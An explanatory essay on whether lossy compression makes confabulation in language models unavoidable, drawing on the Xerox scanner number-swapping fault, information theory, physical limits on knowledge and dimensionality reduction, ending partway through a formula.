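# Does Lossy Compression Make Confabulation Unavoidable?

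## The claim and the terms it needs

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes state falsehoods as fluently as truths. When asked for a paper on a narrow subject, a model may give a title, journal and year for one that nobody wrote. People do something similar when they sincerely remember events that never took place. One explanation for both is that the world contains more detail than any brain or computer can store, so each keeps a shortened version and produces something plausible when a question calls for a detail that version lacks. If this is right, any finite system will give some false answers, and engineers can make them rarer but cannot eliminate them.

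The vocabulary of this explanation comes from data compression, and so does its best-known example, a fault in Xerox office machines.

### The Xerox fault

In July 2013, a Xerox WorkCentre, a combined scanner, copier and printer, changed some of the numbers on a construction plan it copied. The German computer scientist David Kriesel investigated and reported his findings in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*. Each room on the plan had a small box giving its floor area, and some boxes in the copy held the wrong figure, neatly printed. The true areas of three rooms were 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, according to The Recycler's *Xerox MFPs and scanners can alter numbers on scanned documents* (2013), a trade report from that August. The writer Ted Chiang (2023) says in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* that all three boxes in the copy read 14.13.

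The mistake came to light only because a room marked 14 square metres was plainly larger than its neighbour, marked about 22. Kriesel then ran the plan through two models of the machine. One made the same errors every time. The other made different errors on each of three runs, so the three identical labels are one outcome among several. In a cost table, a 65 had also become an 85, and the only clue was that the column should have risen steadily and did not. When he scanned a test page of small printed numbers, many of the sixes came back as well-formed eights, with the dent on the left side that a six lacks. He had switched off text recognition, so the machine was swapping pieces of the picture rather than misreading characters.

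The swapping came from the way the machine saved space. Its files used JBIG2, a format for black-and-white pages. A printed page repeats many shapes, such as hundreds of nearly identical letter e's, so the software cuts the page into small patches and groups the ones that look alike. For each group it stores one representative and a list of the places where that shape belongs, and it prints the representative at each of those places. Kriesel explained in an earlier note, *First assumptions on the xerox scan error cause*, that the software reuses a patch as long as the resulting error is not "too high". If the matching is too loose, a six joins a group whose representative is an eight and prints as an eight. On the floor plan, the boxes looked enough alike that the software could use one for all three.

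JBIG2 also allows a lossless version of the same method. The software can store, alongside each representative, a small image of the differences between it and each patch it replaces, so that the original page can be restored exactly. Kriesel concluded that Xerox had left this correction out, so he blamed a bug in Xerox's software rather than the format, which only specifies how to decompress a file. Xerox at first assured customers that the factory settings were safe, but Kriesel reproduced the fault at those settings. On 12 August the company confirmed that an eight-year-old bug could alter numbers in every compression mode. The first patches came out ten days later (Chiang dates the fix to 2014) and turned off pattern matching. Chiang also refers to a photocopier, but a correction in HuffPost UK's *Xerox Machines Randomly Changing Numbers On Documents Says Researcher David Kriesel* records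 Xerox's statement that the fault affected scans and not plain photocopies.

Chiang is interested in how the damage looked. Most people know that fuzziness in an over-compressed photograph means detail has been lost. If the machine had printed blurry labels, anyone holding the plan would have seen that something was missing and gone back to the original. But the labels were sharp, so readers had no visible reason to check them.

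### Loss, omission and invention

In compression, an encoder turns data into a shorter stored form, and a decoder turns that form back into something usable. If the decoder can recover the original exactly, the compression is lossless. If it can recover only an approximation, the compression is lossy, and whatever the encoder dropped cannot be recovered. Chiang notes that people use lossless methods for text and computer programs, where one wrong character can be disastrous, and often accept lossy ones for photographs, sound and video. The Xerox machine applied a lossy method to pages of numbers. Kriesel concluded that, legally, nobody can use such a file to prove which character was on the paper where a reused patch now appears.

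Take the room of 21.11 square metres and suppose the encoder has not kept its figure. Several things might now stand in the box:

- A grey smudge, or the words "about 20". This is an omission: the copy leaves a detail out or gives it only coarsely, so it is incomplete without being false.
- The word "illegible". This is an abstention, the equivalent of a person answering "I don't know".
- The words "perhaps 14". This is an error, since 14 is wrong, but the reader has a warning.
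- The figure 14.13, as crisp as every other figure on the page. This is a confabulation: a specific, false detail, produced as if it were known and without intent to deceive.

The figure 21.11 is lost in all four cases, but they differ in what replaces it. Most of the dispute about compression and false answers is about that difference. The clause about intent separates confabulation from lying. A liar knows the true figure and withholds it, but the Xerox file no longer contained it.

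"Confabulation" comes from clinical psychology, where it means false memories that often fill the gaps left by a damaged memory. Most writing on language models uses "hallucination" instead, but some writers dislike that term because in medicine it means a false perception, such as hearing a voice when nobody is speaking. Von Csefalvay points out in *Just noise in the neurons* that a language model has no eyes or ears, and so has no perceptions to go wrong. Integrative Psych's *Hallucination vs. Confabulation* (2025) traces both words from the clinic into computer science. LIMSWiki's *Hallucination (artificial intelligence)* lists other terms, including "bullshitting", "delusion" and "mirage".

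"Confabulation" is not a perfect fit either. The Skywritings blog post *On LLM "Hallucination" vs "Confabulation"* (2025) prefers the term, but draws on the example of patients with Capgras syndrome, who feel that a familiar face is strange and explain the feeling by deciding that an impostor has replaced their spouse. In this sense, to confabulate is to produce a coherent story that accounts for something odd, with or without a gap in memory. The post adds that patients have feelings about their stories and will defend them, sometimes violently, while a language model feels nothing, and that nobody knows the mechanism in the human case. The term therefore describes a kind of output without specifying its cause.

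### Bits and entropy

Saying that a system holds "less information" than the world requires a unit of information. The unit in use is the bit. Claude Shannon supplied the theory behind it in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) and credited the name to J. W. Tukey. It takes one bit to record the outcome of a fair coin toss, which has two equally likely possibilities. A switch with two stable positions can store one bit. Ten such switches have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings and can store ten bits, so the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of settings.

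The same rule covers a ten-way choice. A wheel with the digits 0 to 9 on its rim has ten positions, and log₂ 10 is about 3.32, so one decimal digit is worth about three and a third bits. A room label such as 21.11 has four digits. If every digit were equally likely in every place, one label would take about 13.3 bits and three labels about 40. Keep one label and use it three times, and the bill falls back to about 13, plus a little for noting where the copies go. (The Xerox machine stored pixels and not digits, but the saving arises in the same way.)

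Real choices are seldom equally likely, and here entropy comes in. The entropy of a source is the average number of bits per item that an exact description needs, if the description makes the best use of the probabilities. Shannon's formula, for outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A fair coin has an entropy of exactly 1 bit per toss. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits per toss, because a good code can abbreviate the long, predictable runs of heads. A thousand tosses of the bent coin can therefore be compressed without loss to about 470 bits on average. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero because there is nothing to record. Entropy is greatest, for a given number of outcomes, when all are equally likely.

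Shannon proved that entropy is also the lower limit on how short a code can be on average and still allow exact recovery. He also proved that codes can come as close to this limit as one likes, so compression has to be lossy only below it. A description can often become much shorter before it reaches the limit. Shannon estimated that ordinary English is roughly 50 per cent redundant, meaning that the structure of the language fixes about half of what people write, even if one considers only structure spanning up to about eight letters.

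Shannon's measure of information leaves out meaning, which he considered irrelevant to the engineering problem. The labels 14.13 and 21.11 take the same number of bits, whether they are in the right rooms or the wrong ones. An argument that a shortage of bits leads to false statements therefore needs more than a count of bits.

### The argument in five steps

With these terms the argument can go down in five steps. Writers who hold it usually run several of them together.

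1. A finite system holds less information than the world contains.
2. It must therefore discard some of that information.
3. Discarding information causes wrong outputs.
4. Some of the wrong outputs are confident inventions, that is, confabulations.
5. Such errors can be reduced but never eliminated.

Steps 1 and 2 concern the encoder and don't yet involve error. The abstract of *Descriptive versus Regulatory Uncertainty in Bounded Predictive Systems* (2026) combines them in the claim that any system that models the world with finite capacity must compress. It adds that all compression entails a prior, meaning a built-in expectation about what is likely, and that this prior is the system's bias. This helps defend the later steps, because a decoder would use such an expectation to fill a gap.

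Steps 3 and 4 concern the decoder. Step 3 moves from missing detail to false output, and step 4 moves from false output in general to the sharp, unflagged kind that the Xerox machine printed. Step 5 adds a claim about every possible improvement, so a person can accept the first four steps without accepting the fifth.

### Who holds it, and how strongly

Chiang, a science-fiction writer, made the best-known version of the argument in a February 2023 essay. He asks the reader to imagine losing the internet for good and saving a copy of all its text on a private server with only one per cent of the space required. Lossless compression could not make the text fit. A lossy program might, if it had enormous computing power to find statistical regularities in the text and stored those instead of the words. The owner could no longer search for an exact quotation but could ask questions and get the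 gist. Chiang says ChatGPT is much like this, a blurry JPEG of all the text on the Web (JPEG is the usual lossy format for photographs). Because its approximations are grammatical sentences, they do not look like approximations.

False answers are then compression artifacts, like the wrong room labels, and are plausible enough that one has to check the original to catch them. If a program has to rebuild text after ninety-nine per cent of it has gone, Chiang writes, we should expect much of the result to be "entirely fabricated". The ninety-nine per cent figure comes from his thought experiment, not from measuring a model. He attributes the filling-in to interpolation. An image program that has lost a pixel averages the neighbouring pixels, and he thinks ChatGPT does something similar when it describes, in the style of the Declaration of Independence, losing a sock in the dryer.

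Chiang's essay also describes a case in which a much smaller description loses nothing. Suppose a file holds a million worked examples of arithmetic. The best way to shrink it is probably to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator program, which would reproduce all the examples perfectly and solve any others. Chiang mentions the Hutter Prize, a cash award for the best lossless compression of a one-gigabyte piece of Wikipedia. The zip format reduced that file to about 300 megabytes, and the record when he wrote was about 115. Marcus Hutter, who offers the prize, believes that the greatest compression comes from understanding the text. Chiang doubted that the language models of the time had that sort of understanding, and suspected that they seemed clever partly because they were lossy. He argued that a lossless ChatGPT would answer every question with a verbatim quotation,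 and people would think of it as a slightly better search engine.

Chiang is cautious about step 5. Some blurriness is welcome, as when a model restates a fact in new words, and some is outright fabrication. He says it is unclear whether engineers can keep the first kind while removing the second, and he expected an answer in the near future. A JPEG gets worse each time it is saved again, so he says the analogy with lossy compression will no longer apply if models ever write text as good as the text they learned from, good enough to train their successors.

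Two papers by a single author make the claim without that caution. *Hallucination as an Inevitable Byproduct of Intelligence in Large Language Models* calls hallucination an "unavoidable structural property" of generative intelligence. It argues that generalisation, the ability to handle cases that were not in the training data, rests on lossy compression. Lossy compression in turn makes reconstruction necessary, with learned expectations supplying missing or ambiguous details, some of which will be false. The paper compares this with errors of human recall, and it warns that trying to remove hallucination altogether might destroy the mechanism that makes the models intelligent. This goes beyond step 5, which says only that elimination would fail, because it adds that the attempt might do harm.

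The sequel, *Hallucination-Informed Intelligence*, argues that a lossless kind of abstraction could not solve the problem. It appeals to Shannon's entropy limit, Kolmogorov complexity, and Gregory Chaitin's incompleteness theorem. Kolmogorov complexity measures the information in a text by the length of the shortest program that prints it. Chaitin's theorem shows that a formal system cannot prove that any particular text's complexity exceeds a certain bound. The paper concludes from these that any sufficiently intelligent system must work by lossy compression, and that designers should aim for "hallucination-aware" systems and interfaces that make the limits of the system's knowledge clear.

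*Do You Remember?* (2026), a paper on memory in AI systems, makes the broadest version of the claim, which it calls a unified theory for all generative AI. It proposes that the amount of hallucination is proportional to how much the compression discarded and how much freedom the decoder has in filling in the rest. The theory predicts that models should make fewer errors on common words, which the training data covers heavily, than on rare ones, and that a model that draws faces should do badly on individual details such as a pattern of scars. The paper also argues that fact-checking and training a model on people's ratings of its answers treat the symptoms, because the cause is compressing the training data into a fixed set of numbers.

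Others hold weaker versions. *I Think, Therefore I Hallucinate* (2025) says only that hallucinations are "perhaps" a necessary trade-off for intelligence, creativity and generalisation, and leaves the question open. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) proves a mathematical bound on errors of this type, but presents compression as one separable cause and "not a complete theory of hallucination". Some rival explanations do not start from storage. For example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that training and testing reward models for guessing.

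### Cho's reply

Chiang's essay set off an argument among researchers about whether its comparison with JPEG was fair. Delip Rao said he was not convinced by the comparison. The machine-learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho, in *Are JPEG and LM similar to each other?*, defended it and then used it to argue in the models' favour.

Cho thinks of compression as something that happens to a whole distribution, the full range of possible images or texts with a probability for each, and not to one file at a time. JPEG turns each original image x into a compressed image x′, so the compressed images have a distribution of their own:

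p_compressed(x′) = Σₓ p_JPEG(x′ | x) · p_true(x)

The probability of a compressed image is the total probability of all the originals that compress to it. Since many originals compress to the same image, the distribution of compressed images has fewer likely members and a lower entropy. Suppose an office scans only three plans, equally often, and each shows one room, labelled 14.13 on the first plan, 21.11 on the second and 17.42 on the third. The entropy of the originals is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If all three labels come out of the scanner as 14.13, the entropy of the copies is zero.

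On this picture, "lossy" means that the two distributions do not match, which can happen in two ways. Something that was likely among the originals may become unlikely, as 21.11 and 17.42 have in the imaginary office. Cho calls this mode collapse. Something that was unlikely may also become likely, which he calls hallucination. For example, the scanner produced a cost table with an 85 where the 65 should be, though nobody ever typed that table.

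A language model fits the same scheme, with the training text as the original distribution and training as the compression. The match is never perfect, partly because the data are finite, so the model gives some probability to sentences that are not in its training text. This is a defect in a scanner, but Cho argues that it is the purpose of a language model, because a model that gave no probability to new sentences could only repeat old ones. The same mismatch allows both invention and generalisation.

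Cho's "hallucination" is therefore broader than confabulation. Suppose the training text includes many sums but never 245 + 821. A model that gives some probability to the answer 1,066 departs from its training text, and so does a model that gives some to 1,056. Both departures are mismatches in Cho's sense, even though 1,066 is the correct answer. He can therefore agree with Chiang that the mismatch is inevitable without saying how much of it must be false. He would rather researchers study which ingredients of these large models make their departures from the training text turn out so well.

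## Whether a finite mind must lose information

Cho treats some mismatch between a language model and its source as inevitable. A short proof supports the similar but broader claim in steps 1 and 2 of the argument, that any finite system holds less information than the world contains and has to discard some of it.

### Counting states

A memory of n bits has 2ⁿ possible settings. If it tracks something that can be in more than 2ⁿ states, at least two of those states must share a setting, and nobody who sees only that setting can tell which state is the actual one.

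The room labels on Kriesel's floor plan have four digits, so there are 10,000 possible labels. Fourteen bits have 16,384 settings, enough to give every label its own. Ten bits have only 1,024, so at least one setting has to stand for ten or more labels. An engineer can choose which labels share a setting, for instance by keeping the first three digits and dropping the last, but some labels will always have to share. Similarly, no program can shorten every file without loss, because there are fewer short files than long ones.

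The proof works only when the thing remembered has more possible states than the memory has settings. Physics is relevant to both numbers.

On the first, the physicist Jacob Bekenstein found that a region of limited size and energy can hold only a limited amount of information. In ordinary units, which *Dimensional Equations of Entropy* (2015) uses, the bound is

S ≤ 2πkRE / ħc

R is the radius of a sphere that encloses the system, and E is the system's total energy, including the energy equivalent of its mass. k is Boltzmann's constant, ħ is the reduced Planck constant, and c is the speed of light. S is the system's entropy in thermodynamic units, and dividing it by k ln 2 converts it to bits.

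Bekenstein, in *Limitations on quantum information from black hole physics*, gives a rough derivation. Imagine dropping the system into a black hole that meanwhile radiates away exactly as much energy as it gains. The hole ends up as it began, the system has gone, and some radiation has appeared. Total entropy cannot fall, so the system cannot have held more entropy than the radiation carries, and that amount depends only on the system's energy and on how large a hole it takes to swallow it whole. (This version gives a looser constant than 2π.)

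The bound is far above what people seem to remember. For a device one centimetre across, made of ordinary matter, Bekenstein puts the limit at just under 10³⁷ bits, while all the books in the Library of Congress hold about 10¹⁵. An archived encyclopedia entry, *Bekenstein bound*, gives a limit of about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits for a 1.5-kilogram human brain. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* reports the psychologist Thomas Landauer's estimate that people commit about two bits per second to memory, whether the material is pictures, words or music. Over a lifetime that comes to somewhat more than 10⁹ bits. His estimate is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten, but the bound for a brain is about 10³³ times higher.

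The physical bound on a mind's capacity is loose partly because it counts every arrangement of the system's smallest constituents, down to quarks and electrons. A magnetic tape stores data in patches of many atoms each, so it has far fewer usable states than its atoms have arrangements. *Genesis* says that the bound would allow a single hydrogen atom to hold about four million bits, and that it is probably at least a hundred times too high. The bound means that a mind's capacity is finite, but it doesn't help us find how much a real mind can hold.

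An observer is part of the world, so comparing the two does not require counting all the world's states. In *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995), Thomas Breuer proved that observers cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains them. The result holds for classical and quantum systems, whether deterministic or random. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains that in the classical case this is because the observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole system.

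Suppose the observer consists of ten switches and the rest of the world is one more switch, which can move independently. The whole has 2,048 states and the observer has 1,024, so each state of the observer is compatible with two states of the whole. Even if the observer uses one of its own switches as a copy of the outside one, the copy can be wrong, and the state of the ten switches doesn't show whether it is.

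*Epistemic Horizons and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* (2018) traces the line of thought that includes Breuer's theorem back to Karl Popper, who argued in 1950 that no physical system can perfectly predict its own behaviour. *Physical unknowables* recounts Popper's discussion of Tristram Shandy, the narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel, who takes longer to write his life than to live it. In *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) proved a theorem that severely restricts self-observation, even in a system with an added component that monitors the rest.

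### A limit that more memory cannot lift

David Wolpert's limits on knowledge do not depend on how much a mind can store, though they resemble limits that do. In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), he considers any device that answers yes-or-no questions about the universe it belongs to, whether by observing, predicting or remembering. He describes the device by two functions, X and Y, on the set of all possible histories of the universe. For a history u, X(u) is the device's setup, including the question it is to answer, and Y(u) is its answer, 1 for yes and −1 for no.

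The device "infers" a quantity Γ if, for each possible value γ, some set-up x guarantees that the device correctly answers whether Γ = γ. In symbols, if X(u) = x, then Y(u) = 1 exactly when Γ(u) = γ. The definition is lenient, since a device counts as inferring Γ even if it is right by accident.

Even so, every device fails on something. Suppose Γ is the device's own answer, and the device is asked whether that answer will be "no". Both "yes" and "no" would be wrong. The same problem arises with a question about the outside world. Consider all the states the universe could be in at noon if the device answers "yes" at eleven. At ten, the device is asked whether the universe will be outside that set of states at noon. It doesn't help to add a second device for the questions the first gets wrong, and a third to choose between them, because the three together form a larger device to which the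 same argument applies. Wolpert also proves that two devices cannot infer each other's answers if every set-up of one is compatible with every set-up of the other.

These theorems show that no device can be guaranteed right about everything, even in a finite, deterministic universe and even if the device is more powerful than any computer. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) traces this limit to the device being part of the universe it is reasoning about. The theorems give little support to an argument from compression, because the limit applies even to a device that has lost no information, and more memory would not remove it. Wolpert's definition also allows only two answers. A device that could reply "I don't know" to the question it would otherwise get wrong would still fail to infer the answer, but it would not have said anything false.

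### Mirroring and modelling

Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, argues for steps 1 and 2 from limits closer to engineering. A physical agent has finite memory, processes information at a finite rate, and receives it through a channel of finite capacity. An agent without these limits would need infinite energy and infinite size. So no agent can keep its internal states in one-to-one correspondence with the world's, and Li concludes that an agent cannot mirror reality and has to model it.

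Li also gives a reason why an agent should want to discard detail. To learn what follows from a situation, an agent has to meet that situation more than once, and raw observations almost never repeat. Take a tiny camera with 100 pixels, each black or white, that records thirty pictures a second for eighty years. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible pictures. Li uses the formula

P ≈ 1 − exp(−T² / 2N)

for the chance that any picture turns up twice among T pictures drawn from N possible ones. For this camera the chance is about two in a billion. (The formula treats all pictures as equally likely. Real scenes repeat more than that, but real cameras also have millions of pixels.) An agent that ignores lighting and sensor noise, and so lumps many pictures together, will meet the same situation again and again. Li calls this coarse-graining.

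The rest of Li's case is less secure. Li sets a ceiling on how complex an agent's changes of state can be, based on the physicist Rolf Landauer's principle that erasing a bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is now the temperature. Li claims in the abstract to prove this ceiling, but introduces it as a postulate in the body of the paper. The ceiling is also about as unhelpful as Bekenstein's bound, since Landauer's principle would allow a brain running on 20 watts at body temperature to erase some 7 × 10²¹ bits every second. And Li measures the complexity of a change by the shortest program that describes it, which is different from the number of bits the change erases, because a very short program can erase a great many bits.

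The claim about mirroring still holds, because it follows from finite memory by a counting argument. But the details that Li's agent discards are mostly nuisances, such as changes in lighting and irrelevant background movement, and the agent learns because it discards them.

### What a system can afford to lose

A record can be shortened without losing information. Kriesel's floor plan showed the walls and labeled each room with its area. If the drawing is to scale, someone who keeps only the walls can work out the areas again. Checking the labels against the walls is roughly how the Xerox error came to light. The counting argument covers every conceivable state, including plans whose labels contradict their walls. A memory that has to store only correct plans needs no settings for the others.

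Dittrich and Kinne (2025) argue in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* that no system can store all its past observations, because their description grows in proportion to time and soon exceeds any finite capacity. This is true as long as the observations keep adding new information. But if a clock has struck every hour since Monday, the full record of its strikes is hardly longer on Friday than on Tuesday, because it only has to state the pattern and how long it has lasted.

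Random ten-digit phone numbers, by contrast, take about 33 bits each, and no rule leads from one to the next. A person who used 10⁹ bits of memory only for phone numbers could hold about thirty million of them. For unstructured facts like these, step 2 holds once the list is too long to fit in memory.

Even if a system loses information permanently, it may have no use for that information. For example, suppose one bent coin lands heads nine times in ten and another only once in ten. Someone picks one of the coins at random and tosses it three times, and an observer has to remember enough to judge which coin it was.

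Once the observer knows the number of heads, the order of the tosses doesn't help identify the coin. Two heads and a tail, for example, can come in three orders, which are equally likely whichever coin was tossed. Statisticians call the number of heads a sufficient statistic for the coin because, given that number, the probability of each order is the same for every coin. An observer who keeps only the count therefore loses information about the tosses without losing any about the coin.

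An observer with less memory could record only which side came up more often. This loses some information, since three heads are stronger evidence than two, but it is a much better use of one bit than recording the first toss.

| What the observer keeps | Bits needed, on average | Bits it gives about the coin |
|---|---|---|
| All three tosses, in order | 2.27 | 0.86 |
| The number of heads | 1.84 | 0.86 |
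| Which side came up more often | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| The first toss only | 1.00 | 0.53 |

The last column shows the mutual information between the record and the coin, which is how much the record reduces the observer's uncertainty about the coin, in bits. That uncertainty starts at one bit, and even the full record doesn't remove all of it.

Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek turned this kind of trade into a general method, the information bottleneck. Let X be the full data, Y the thing that matters and T what the system keeps. The method looks for the T that makes

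I(X;T) − β · I(T;Y)

as small as possible, where I stands for mutual information and β is the number of bits of storage that one bit about Y is worth. It is a close relative of the rate-distortion function, but it measures loss by what T no longer reveals about Y.

The cognitive scientist Henry Conklin, in *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, gives examples of lossy compression in animals. Vervet monkeys have alarm calls for eagles, snakes and leopards, and each call identifies which of the three the animal is but leaves out nearly everything else about it. Giant clams use only two categories, movement and no movement, and slam shut if something swims by.

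The information a system can safely discard depends on its task, so a loss that is harmless for one task can matter for another. The MP3 format drops sounds that people cannot hear, and Conklin points out that an MP3 of a dog whistle would probably discard the only information in the recording. This supports the other side of the argument, because a chatbot has no fixed list of questions and its designers cannot know in advance which details it will never need.

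### Incomplete and false

A system can lose a detail that someone needs without getting anything wrong. A street map leaves out trees, front doors and people, but every street and junction on it may still be correct.

The ten-bit memory for room labels keeps three digits, so it stores 21.11 square metres as 21.1, the same setting it uses for all ten labels from 21.10 to 21.19. The report "between 21.10 and 21.19" is true of all ten rooms, while "21.14" is true of only one. With any encoder, however crude, a decoder that reports the whole group of states sharing a setting cannot be wrong, as long as the encoder has worked correctly. The decoder can be wrong when it picks one member of the group and reports it as fact. The bit count therefore shows that a decoder with too little memory must sometimes be either vague or wrong, but it does not determine which.

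However, some representations make claims by leaving things out. If a railway timetable lists no train at 3.15, travellers rightly conclude that there isn't one, so a timetable that omits a real train misleads them. A street map is not usually expected to show every tree. An omission can therefore amount to a falsehood, but only where the list is understood to be complete.

Leaving information out is not always a defect, because a complete copy can be useless even when there is room for it. In Lewis Carroll's novel *Sylvie and Bruno Concluded* (1893), a visitor describes how his country's mapmakers used larger and larger scales until they reached "a mile to the mile". The farmers objected that the map would block the sunlight, so the people now use the country itself as its map, which he says does nearly as well. In Jorge Luis Borges's short story *On Exactitude in Science* (1946), an empire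 makes a map of its own size, but later generations find it useless and abandon it to the weather.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) shows several frames of dots, all made from the same pattern of black and white bars with different amounts of random noise. Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a dot-by-dot list. In a frame of 900 dots where noise has flipped one in ten, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes a little over 420 bits instead of 900, and loses nothing. Someone who says only "bars, with ten per cent noise" uses far fewer bits and still says something true about the frame, but anyone who guesses a particular dot from the bars will be wrong about one time in ten. Dennett accepts such errors. He thinks two observers can reasonably choose different patterns in the same data, with one tolerating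 more errors to get a simpler description.

Dittrich and Kinne go further and argue that pressure to compress pushes a system towards the truth. A rule that fits only by coincidence needs a note for every exception. "The sun rises when the cock crows" needs one for each morning the cock is silent, whereas a rule that captures the cause covers new mornings without any added notes. They offer this as a framework to be tested and acknowledge that nobody has worked out how fast the exceptions accumulate. If they are even partly right, limited memory can reduce some kinds of error.

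Good representations sometimes contain falsehoods as well as omissions. In *True Enough* (2004), the philosopher Catherine Elgin points out that science is full of statements that scientists know to be false. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, and no real gas is like that. Elgin calls such statements "felicitous falsehoods". They bring out something that real gases have in common, and for many purposes the inaccuracy doesn't matter. She concludes that a theory of knowledge that required every statement to be true would have to reject much of what we consider our best understanding of the world.

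This partly supports the argument from compression, since finite minds evidently rely on false representations as well as partial ones. But a physicist who uses the ideal gas law knows that it breaks down at high pressure, and does not believe that molecules are points. Everyone in the field has learned not to take the false detail literally, so it is not a confabulation.

### When everything counts as compression

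Steps 1 and 2 may also have little content. Every finite representation leaves out most of the world. If that is enough to make it a lossy compression, then a thermostat that has two settings and responds only to temperature is also a lossy compression of the world.

*Compression Presupposes Its Object*, an essay submitted to the online forum LessWrong, objects to the related thesis that intelligence is compression. The essay argues that if the thesis is broad enough to be true, it is equally true of a crystal or a logic gate, and so explains nothing about intelligence in particular. The forum's automated filter rejected the essay, whose author had used AI to polish it, but the objection does not depend on who makes it. It applies at least as strongly here. A thermostat discards almost all information about its surroundings but never invents anything. Steps 1 and 2 are true of both thermostats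 and chatbots, so they cannot by themselves explain why only the chatbots confabulate.

The essay also draws a distinction that could be used to repair the argument. Compression in the strict sense starts with an existing object and shortens it, which is different from merely having a compact description. A language model's training text is such an object, and Conklin puts it at roughly tens of terabytes, compared with gigabytes for the model. One can then ask whether the model has kept a particular fact from that text, and the answer could be yes or no.

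Compression can only discard information that the encoder received, and no encoder ever received "the world." Conklin notes that much of what people know never reaches the internet, and that the internet is a biased sample of what people write. A model that cannot give an unpublished phone number, for example, has not discarded that number. Much of what any system lacks is information it never had, so the claim in Step 2 that a finite system must throw information away does not explain its absence.

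The phrase "gap between representation and reality" therefore covers claims of very different strength. Counting proves that a finite system draws fewer distinctions than a large enough world contains, and Breuer's theorem extends this to any observer inside the system observed. Whether the missing distinctions matter depends on the case. They matter to someone trying to memorise a billion phone numbers, but not to someone who has counted the heads in a series of coin tosses and forgotten their order. Neither the counting argument nor the physics establishes the further claim that the representation must be false.

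## What is lost when many dimensions are reduced to few

People often state the argument from compression in terms of dimensions, the numbers needed to specify something. They say the world has far more dimensions than a brain or a neural network, so the smaller space has to misrepresent the larger one. Taken literally, this version concerns a limit on how many numbers a system keeps, whereas the counting argument concerns a limit on how many bits it keeps, and a system can have too few of one but enough of the other.

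Suppose every room on Kriesel's floor plan is a rectangle, so its length and width make it a point in a plane. If an encoder may keep only one number per room, but that number can be long enough, it can interleave the digits of the two measurements. A room 4.13 metres by 3.72 becomes 431732, and anyone who knows the method can recover both measurements. This halves the number of dimensions without losing information. By contrast, a system that has a thousand dimensions but records only yes or no in each can hold only 1,000 bits.

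Interleaving the digits of two measurements packs them into one number but doesn't preserve distances. A room 3.99 metres by 3.72 becomes 339792 and a room 4.00 by 3.72 becomes 430702, although they differ by only a centimetre. The representations in neural networks, like most useful ones, keep similar things close together, so that what a system learns about one thing carries over to similar things. When an encoder has to preserve this closeness, the number of dimensions itself matters.

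### Points that collide

The simplest way to reduce two dimensions to one is to drop a coordinate. If the encoder keeps only a room's length, a room 4 metres by 3 and a room 4 metres by 5 are both encoded as 4, and no decoder can determine from the 4 whether the floor area is 12 square metres or 20. Keeping only the area instead distinguishes these two rooms, but gives a room 3 metres by 4 and a room 2 metres by 6 the same code, 12.

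No continuous rule avoids collisions altogether. (A rule is continuous if a small enough change in the input makes only a small change in the output, which is not true of the digit trick.) The Borsuk–Ulam theorem, which Stanisław Ulam conjectured and Karol Borsuk proved in 1933, gives a striking example. Any continuous map from the surface of a ball to a plane sends some pair of exactly opposite points to the same place. More generally, for a sphere in a space of n + 1 dimensions and any continuous map f from it to n dimensions, there is a point x with

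f(x) = f(−x)

where −x is the point opposite x.

The case of a circle and a line has a short proof. Let D be the temperature at a point on the Earth's equator minus the temperature at the opposite point. Walking halfway round the equator swaps the two points, so D changes sign. If temperature varies continuously, D must be zero somewhere along the way, which means the two opposite points there are equally warm.

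The Borsuk–Ulam theorem implies that at any moment two opposite places on Earth have the same temperature and the same air pressure. Someone given only those two numbers could not tell which of the two places they came from, though no two places on Earth are farther from each other. Using too few dimensions can therefore give the same record to things that are as different as possible, not only to near-duplicates.

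This is good support for the literal version of the claim, but it establishes only that detail is lost. Someone with the two readings could still truthfully answer that they come from one place or the other. The theorem also assumes that every point on the sphere can occur. If only a few hundred weather stations matter, two of them will rarely have exactly the same readings, and a slight change to the rule would separate any that did.

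### When little or nothing is lost

Many kinds of data have far fewer degrees of freedom than coordinates. *Dimensionality—neuroscience's red herring?* (Perich, 2026) gives the example of an article printed on a sheet of paper and folded into a crane. The crane is three-dimensional, but two numbers still locate any word on the sheet. Its intrinsic dimension is therefore two, and unfolding it loses none of the text.

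Perich also describes recordings from hundreds of grid cells, neurons that track where a rat is. Each moment of activity was a list of hundreds of numbers, but most of the activity lay within about six dimensions. Within those six, it lay on the surface of a torus, a doughnut shape on which two numbers specify a position. Those two numbers were enough to decode the rat's movements very accurately.

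Researchers have to check case by case whether data have a low intrinsic dimension. Perich notes that in some recordings from mice, capturing the response to a stimulus took nearly all the neurons, and he expects estimates of dimension to rise as experiments move beyond simple laboratory tasks. The number of coordinates required can also exceed the intrinsic dimension. A globe's surface has an intrinsic dimension of two, because latitude and longitude locate any point on it, but a continuous map that keeps every point separate needs three coordinates. The Borsuk–Ulam theorem shows that any continuous flat map of the globe puts at least two different points in the same place.

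Even without such structure, a system can save many dimensions if it only needs the distances between points. William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved this in a lemma published in 1984, which Freksen (2021) explains in *An Introduction to Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms*. For any n points and any tolerance ε between 0 and 1, there is a map f into m dimensions, with m proportional to (log n)/ε², such that every pair of points x and y satisfies

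(1 − ε) ‖x − y‖² ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖² ≤ (1 + ε) ‖x − y‖²

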